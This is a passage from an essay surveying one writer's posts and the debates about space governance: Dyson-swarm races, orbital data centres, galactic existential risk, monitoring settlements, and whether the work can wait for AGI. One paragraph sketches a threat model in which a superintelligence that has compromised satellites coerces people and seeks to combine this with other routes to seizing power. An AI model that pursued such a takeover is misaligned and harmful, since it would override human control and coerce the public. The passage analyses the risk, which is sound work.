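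In Stone's illustration of the race, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. At one doubling every eight months, this corresponds to a head start of about a year and a half. The second mover would still have a sixth of their combined energy, vastly more than humanity uses today. To control the Solar System, the leader would have to disable the other swarm or take over its sunlight. Stone mentioned lasers and missiles but said it was unclear exactly how this would work.

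### Whether anyone would get a head start

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who writes AI forecasts, asked why Stone was so confident that a swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. Stone admitted that the range was "not well justified within the post" and called it a subjective opinion. It came mostly from an unpublished version of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, in which Stone had tried using asteroids, building closer to the Sun and accounting for refining. The model was unfinished, and Stone also worried about publishing an argument that swarms are easier to build than people think. Kokotajlo saw no danger in publishing it.

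Kokotajlo thought construction could be much faster. A colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow about 100-trillion-fold to match the mass of Mercury. If it doubled every month, this would take about four years, ignoring problems such as heat. Stone agreed that five years was far too long to make a collector and suggested that it might take days or weeks, unless a scarce material such as argon for the engines slowed production.

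Stone also mistakenly called the five years "essentially the doubling time" in the original plan. Fifty-five doublings at five years each would take 275 years. The plan is much faster because each collector can power the launch of material for hundreds more while earlier batches are still being processed. Stone's lower limit of 20 years therefore looks especially weak. Faster growth would also make a head start more valuable. With monthly doublings, a swarm that started a year earlier would be about 4,000 times larger.

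Kokotajlo also objected that nobody would get such a head start. Anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too. Every power with the technology would be racing to grow its economy, and waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century.

Stone replied that a country far behind on Earth might overtake the leader by putting its effort into space. It might already own mines there, invest more than others would consider sensible, build slowly in secret, or act while its rivals were struggling to survive. Stone thought no economy on Earth could compete with a finished swarm, but conceded that a much more intelligent AI might. Stone would be scared to control a swarm with only human-level AI if somebody on Earth had a superintelligence.

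This reply explains how a weaker country might get ahead, but not why the leader would fail to respond. Suppose industry on Earth also grows 80-fold in the four years before a rival notices the swarm. The rival then has to spend 80 times as much, but its resources have grown by the same factor. A head start is decisive only if growth is faster in space than on Earth, or continues in space after growth on Earth has slowed.

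Tom Davidson, who has written about how one actor could outgrow the rest of the world, suspected that growth on Earth would give the leader a decisive advantage before it went to space, because the economy might be able to grow by many orders of magnitude here. Davidson wasn't sure, but if he is right, the second stage may add little. Stone replied that a leader might be able to shut others out of space or defend resources it had claimed first, and that growth on Earth would eventually reach a limit.

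There is such a limit, because energy use produces heat. If humanity used about 100 times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by roughly 0.7°C. Growth in energy use would then have to slow or move to space, though the economy could still grow by using energy more efficiently. But a hundredfold increase may be more than enough for one country to dominate the others. Stone accepted that it was unclear which stage mattered more and was open to the second "not mattering very much", a large step back from a weight of 30%.

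A third commenter doubted that anyone could build a swarm in secret. Most of the necessary technologies don't exist, and the people developing them work separately and are short of money. The commenter compared getting from their work to a self-replicating factory in deep space with getting from a medieval blacksmith to a modern gigafactory. A research programme larger than Apollo could close the gap faster, but everybody would notice. AI could do much of the research without such a large workforce, which weakens the comparison with Apollo. But other countries would probably have similar AI by then, so their technology would be advancing too.

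The second stage is therefore most likely to matter if several powers on Earth are closely matched and one moves its industry into space while the others hesitate.

### Satellites and orbital data centres

Space could also matter in the first stage. In a 2026 post about AI takeover and satellites, Stone considered what a superintelligence could achieve if it had compromised hundreds of satellites but controlled nothing on the ground. Stone concluded that it could cause serious disruption and coerce people, but probably couldn't gain lasting control, because most important systems on the ground have backups. Satellites would be more useful to it if it combined them with other ways of seizing power.

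Stone treats data centres in orbit as an early move towards a Dyson swarm. The November 2025 post mentioned Google's Project Suncatcher and Elon Musk's talk of thousands of solar-powered AI satellites. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave Musk's company SpaceX permission to launch up to a million satellites. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must launch one satellite of the Starmind constellation by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Nine companies have plans for orbital data centres, but the FCC has approved only SpaceX's.

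Companies are preparing some of the hardware. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned with SpaceX for use in space, according to Jewett (2026) in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*. SpaceX will put it in the Starmind satellites, Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind*.

In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects SpaceX to build at most a pilot fleet of computing satellites. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year and says this will take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 annual launches of its Starship rocket. In four independent cost models, computing in orbit costs from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as the same capacity on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the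 FCC to reject SpaceX's plan, but the figure of thousands of launches comes from SpaceX's own filing.

Even if SpaceX met that target, at 100 gigawatts a year it would take almost four trillion years to match the sunlight caught by 0.1% of a Dyson swarm. Starmind satellites have to be launched from Earth, and those already in orbit don't help build more. The business could give its owner money, experience and a reason to want more solar power in space, but the growth that worries Stone starts only when machines can make new collectors from material they have mined there.

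## What Stone thinks should be done, and why now

Stone's proposals range from a system of government for the galaxy to changes in how companies mine asteroids. Stone proposed the galactic system first, in the June 2025 post on interstellar travel.

### Six requirements and a ban

If billions of independent star systems make a galactic x-risk close to certain, something has to stop every one of them from starting it. Stone listed six things a governance system would need in order to do this:

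- It spreads through the reachable universe ahead of the settlers, or with them.
- Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
- It knows every possible route to a galactic x-risk or to astronomical suffering.
- It can observe any activity that might lead there.
- It has the power to stop anyone who tries.
- It can find emerging alien civilisations and either join their systems of government or work with them.

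Stone remarked that the third, fourth and fifth requirements basically describe God. Humanity might therefore have to build a superintelligence before settling other stars. Stone also suggested a back door that would allow a galactic x-risk to go ahead if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. This is hard to reconcile with the second requirement, since anyone who wanted to destroy the galaxy would look for the back door.

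Stone admitted that the system had "very authoritarian vibes" and hoped a long reflection would find a way to reconcile it with freedom, or make people wise enough to do without it. Stone wanted a ban on interstellar travel until humanity had solved these problems, but didn't explain in the post who would enforce it. By November 2025 Stone was also taking seriously the worry that a world government strong enough to stop interstellar travel might be so stable that civilisation would stagnate under it, which would defeat the ban's purpose of keeping the future open.

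There may be plenty of time to decide. Stone cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a crewed interstellar mission a 25% chance by 2116 and a 50% chance by 2248. But probes would probably leave earlier, and Stone thought an interstellar mission was plausible within a few decades.

### The point of no return

A ban is most valuable if nobody can undo the first launch. Stone's earlier post on Mars put the point of no return even sooner, at around the first self-sustaining colony there. In June 2025 Stone was less worried, reasoning that a ship launched in the next couple of decades would be slow and its passengers probably wouldn't rush on to the next star. People in a faster ship could catch up and invite them to join the governance system. For example, a ship travelling at 5% of the speed of light would take 88 years to cover the 4.4 light years to Alpha Centauri. A ship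 ten times faster could leave 79 years later and arrive at the same time.

The settlers might refuse the invitation. Stone disliked where a refusal could lead, and noted that the settlers might be able to defend themselves. Stone's later estimates make this a bigger problem. If a new settlement is easy to attack for only about 20 years, anyone hoping to impose rules on it has to arrive within that time. Catching up would be even harder if the settlers released self-replicating probes.

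Ten days after publishing the post, Stone returned to the subject of Mars in a comment, recalling the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that a self-sustaining colony would drift away from Earth's culture and that Earth could no longer control it. But Mars is much easier to reach than another star. If people could still bring settlers at Alpha Centauri under common rules, the obstacle to controlling a Mars colony would have to be political rather than distance.

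### Powerful, divergent and abundant

By February 2026 Stone had decided that the June proposal "wasn't a very good plan" and started again from the causes of the problem. Stone thought a catastrophe becomes inevitable when the actors in space are numerous, powerful enough to start one, and different enough to go their own way. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger. Stone also wanted any solution to put most of the universe's resources to good use, avoid raising the risk of astronomical suffering, and leave people free to choose their own values.

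One way to make actors less powerful is to limit how much energy and matter each may own to less than the amount needed to start a catastrophe. An enforcer with far greater resources would deal with anyone who exceeded the limit. Civilisations might get round it by pooling their resources, so the enforcer would also have to oversee their communications and draw their borders. Stone thought this conflicted deeply with free will. The enforcer might also become corrupt or start a catastrophe itself. Neighbouring civilisations could enforce the limit together instead, but a few that thought it was silly could combine their resources and break it.

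A limit of this kind helps only against catastrophes that take a lot of energy. Stone accepted that it might not stop self-replicating spacecraft or dangerous ideas. It might not stop vacuum decay either. Stone guessed that triggering it would take at least the energy of a star, far more than the Higgs boson route in *Destroying the universe* would need, though the machine for that route might have to be enormous. Nobody could say where to set the limit, because nobody knows how much energy triggering vacuum decay would take.

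Stone thought divergence was probably the easiest feature to remove. Every settlement could run on the same AI systems and receive updates from a central location when researchers discovered a new hazard or improved their moral theories. The settlements would then share a single risk instead of taking a billion separate ones. Stone pointed out that if every star system ran the same program, the chance of a catastrophe would be very close to either 0 or 1. A computer virus or a harmful idea that reached the centre could cripple every settlement. Some independence is therefore useful, and Stone expected the best arrangement to have enough separate colonies to survive local disasters but few enough to monitor.

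If civilisations came to share moral views, they wouldn't need a centre. They might come to agree by discovering the same moral truths, if there are any, or because similar AI designs and the benefits of cooperation led them to similar views. If values stay deeply divided, the remaining options are to enforce rules or to keep everyone weak.

To avoid abundance, humanity could send machines to other stars to gather energy, without any independent settlers. People could live in virtual worlds where they can't affect anything outside. Ord had suggested both ideas in a comment on the June post, along with settlements whose people live happily with technology too simple to endanger anyone else. The virtual worlds would be worthless if digital minds can't have experiences, though Stone thinks they can. The machines would need to be very reliable, because a robotic outpost with a star's energy could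 do as much damage as the settlers it replaced.

Stone could also imagine people no longer wanting to settle the stars. Countries once expected to mine Antarctica and divide it up, but then decided to keep it for wildlife and science. Still, Stone looked forward to a much wiser humanity spreading through space.

All these plans assume that humanity is alone. People can't choose how many alien civilisations there are, and would struggle to agree on rules with species that share none of their history. If aliens exist, a civilisation that stays small might leave the galaxy's safety entirely up to them. Stone found this uncomfortable because it is a reason to expand quickly, which the ban was meant to prevent. Stone declined to choose a favourite plan, to avoid helping lock in any particular goal.

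### Tyranny and monitoring

The commenter Aviel Parrack had long opposed strong space governance because a government that became corrupt or incompetent might be impossible to overthrow. Parrack had come to think that strong governance might be necessary anyway, and proposed giving a government power gradually, as it gave people better assurances about how it would behave. Powerful AI systems with very narrow permissions would handle enforcement.

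Stone replied that a central government might not be necessary. Someone could make sure that each settlement began with a safe system of government and then leave the settlement alone, or neighbouring star systems could watch each other and raise the alarm. The first option depends on designing a system that never needs correcting. Stone acknowledged that the second might lead to wars.

Another commenter, Jacob Watts, suggested monitors that look only for preparations for a catastrophe, instantly delete everything else they see, and alert others instead of acting themselves. Stone liked the idea but worried that someone could trigger vacuum decay before help arrived. By February 2026 Stone was more optimistic, because monitors could probably spot an attempt long before anyone began building the equipment. The proposal therefore works best against threats that take years of visible preparation.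 Watts accepted that faster threats might require powerful local enforcement, which would make privacy hard to protect.

Finnveden got his suggestion of sending AI monitors with the settlers from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Finnveden added that interstellar settlement is so slow and difficult that very capable AI will probably exist first and have plenty of time to work out solutions. This assumes that people solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

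In the June post, Stone had warned that an interstellar mission might leave before anyone built an aligned superintelligence. The Metaculus forecasts make that order look unlikely, at least for crewed missions. A hasty launch is more plausible if AI speeds up technology without making people much wiser, as Stone suggested it might in reply to Finnveden.

Even so, Stone has moved a long way towards Finnveden's view. In February 2026 Stone wrote that AI alignment, along with general work towards viatopia, was the most tractable response to galactic x-risks. Stone thought any plan written now was "extremely likely to be very bad" and that a superintelligence would replace it if people solved alignment. Stone still considered planning worthwhile, partly because it can show which decisions made in the next few decades will be hard to reverse.

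### The case for space governance

Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale, how neglected they are and their tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. In *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected* (January 2020), Tobias Baumann found a reasonably strong case on all three counts and also thought the work was urgent. Fin Moorhouse was more cautious in the February 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours. He thought good foundations could be enormously valuable if they affected how people governed space in the long run, but the path to making a difference looked less clear than for the organisation's top priorities. The profile rated the problem "sometimes recommended".

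Laws written today may have no effect by the time anyone settles another star, so Stone proposes concentrating on preventing a power grab in the coming decades. Stone expects that one country, coalition or AI will eventually set humanity's course, and wants that to happen after a thoughtful, worldwide discussion.

The stakes are the same as in the earlier arguments, since whoever controlled the Sun's energy could decide what happens to everything beyond it. Stone estimated that longtermist work on space governance amounts to about three people working full time. Lists of those involved usually have 10 to 15 names, and Stone was about 90% sure of knowing all of them. The estimate counts only people with longtermist aims, so it doesn't show that space policy as a whole is neglected. Governments, lawyers and think tanks already work on space policy, and 80,000 Hours considered many parts of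 the subject significantly less neglected than its other priorities.

Tractability is harder to establish. In a comment on Stone's February 2025 post, David T, who expected to help direct some commercial research funding in this area, thought a lack of tractability was a bigger problem than neglect. Everyone in the space sector knows that testing weapons on satellites is a terrible idea, but powerful countries have done it. They lack coordination and enforcement, and research doesn't automatically provide either.

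In reply to an earlier comment by David T, Stone had listed problems that could become serious by the 2030s. China and Russia disagree with the United States about how to claim a site for a lunar base, and both sides want to build at the south pole. Old satellites around the Moon can't burn up in an atmosphere, so its orbits may become even more cluttered than Earth's. Dust from mining could erase the first human footprints on the Moon, though Stone thought a small box over some of them would protect 90% of their value.

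Some of these problems look easy to solve, but stopping a company or a superpower that is about to outgrow everyone else is more like David T's example of weapons tests, because the actor that most needs restraining has the least reason to agree. Another commenter, David Manheim, defended the field more modestly. He argued that even if space governance isn't the most valuable thing to work on, it could deserve a small share of effective altruists' effort, because in many possible futures that share would do a great deal of good.

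### Whether the work can wait for AI

The philosopher William MacAskill includes "deep space governance" among six priorities in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the same kind of preparation and summarises a Forethought report on how AI could compress centuries of technological progress into a decade.

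In a comment on that post, Yarrow Bouchard argued that such rapid progress is a reason to leave space governance until later. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years and then produces a century of progress every decade. Ten years of work on space governance would take one year with AGI's help, so waiting would mean finishing in year 11 instead of year 10. Bouchard added that if people couldn't trust AGI to help, there would be a problem with its alignment or abilities, and they should work on that instead. Bouchard saw no more reason to prioritise space than drought-resistant crops or copyright reform. Bouchard also doubted that AGI was close, but the objection doesn't depend on that doubt.

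Stone answered that Bouchard was considering only two outcomes, one where AI goes very badly and one where it solves everything. Stone described four in between:

- Robotics and other technologies advance quickly without AGI.
- Companies control several AGIs with uneven abilities, none of them catastrophically misaligned.
- AGI serves the goals of one person or group but not of humanity as a whole.
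- Rival actors each control an AGI and pursue competing goals.

In any of these cases, machines might be able to build things in space before people were wise enough to govern what the machines built. Leaders might ignore good advice from an AI, or the law might keep AI out of government.

Stone also argued that some early advantages would last even if AI did transform governance. Whoever already controlled asteroids, fuel depots, the lunar poles or rockets would have a head start. New institutions would inherit the arrangements that existed when AGI arrived. It would be hard to remove military systems such as autonomous interceptors or sensors at Lagrange points, where the gravity of two large bodies helps a spacecraft hold its position.

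The first of these matters more if AI develops slowly. Stone noted that if the great acceleration comes closer to 2060 than 2030, companies will have had decades to build industry on asteroids and the Moon. If it instead comes within a few years, there will probably be no asteroid mines to inherit, and the advantages that matter most will be rockets, military systems and existing institutions.

Bouchard was not persuaded, arguing that if AGI froze current arrangements in space, it would presumably also freeze dictatorships, class divisions and military power on Earth, many of which matter more. Nobody could fix all of them in ten years, so people should focus on preventing AGI from having that effect. Bouchard also found it hard to imagine an AI vastly better than people at science but not at law or diplomacy.

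Bouchard is right that lock-in isn't special to space. But the calculation of 11 years against 10 measures governance as an amount of research, when much of it is bargaining. Bentham's Bulldog points out that once superintelligence exists, it will be obvious who holds power, and the winners will have less reason to agree to limits. Before then, every country has some reason to fear that a rival will win. An AI could quickly draft an excellent treaty but still be unable to make the strongest country sign it. This bargaining problem is a better argument for starting early than the claim that AI will lack wisdom, and it applies especially well to space, where most resources have no owner yet.

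### What Stone would do now

In November 2025 Stone proposed three kinds of work. One is to spread longtermist ideas in the space sector, so that the people who plan missions and write policies take the moral importance of large-scale settlement seriously. Another is to take jobs in the space industry to influence its norms from inside, much as some people worried about AI have taken jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

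The third is to press for caution and wider participation in the activities that could lead to a Dyson swarm: asteroid mining, manufacturing in space (especially with self-replicating machines) and space-based solar power. Stone considers it legal to build a swarm today. US law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, allow companies to mine asteroids and sell what they extract, though some people argue that the Outer Space Treaty forbids it. The Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions brought back asteroid material, and few people objected when the agencies behind them kept it. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects solar power in orbit around the Sun. Stone expects the rules for swarms to develop from precedents like these.

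Stone's proposals are less specific than his description of the danger. In his scenario, a mining company wins because it has claims to many asteroids and has already built the infrastructure to use them. Limiting how many asteroids one company could claim would address that directly. Bentham's Bulldog goes further than Stone, suggesting that nobody should take resources in space until there is a plan for using them well, and that some of those resources should be taxed to create happy digital minds.

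Stone's recommendations are cautious. In the November post, Stone doesn't recommend obstructing space projects because of abstract worries, or seizing power to coordinate the galaxy. Elsewhere Stone was sceptical of campaigning for a world government, which would probably fail and might have unpredictable results if it succeeded. Treaties and information sharing seemed safer to Stone, but they fall far short of a system that nobody can overthrow or avoid.

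All of this matters less if the contest for the Solar System never happens, which Stone accepts is possible. Stone has been trying to estimate the share of futures in which one actor gains a decisive advantage in space and not on Earth. If that share is small, the case for putting more people to work on space governance now is much weaker.
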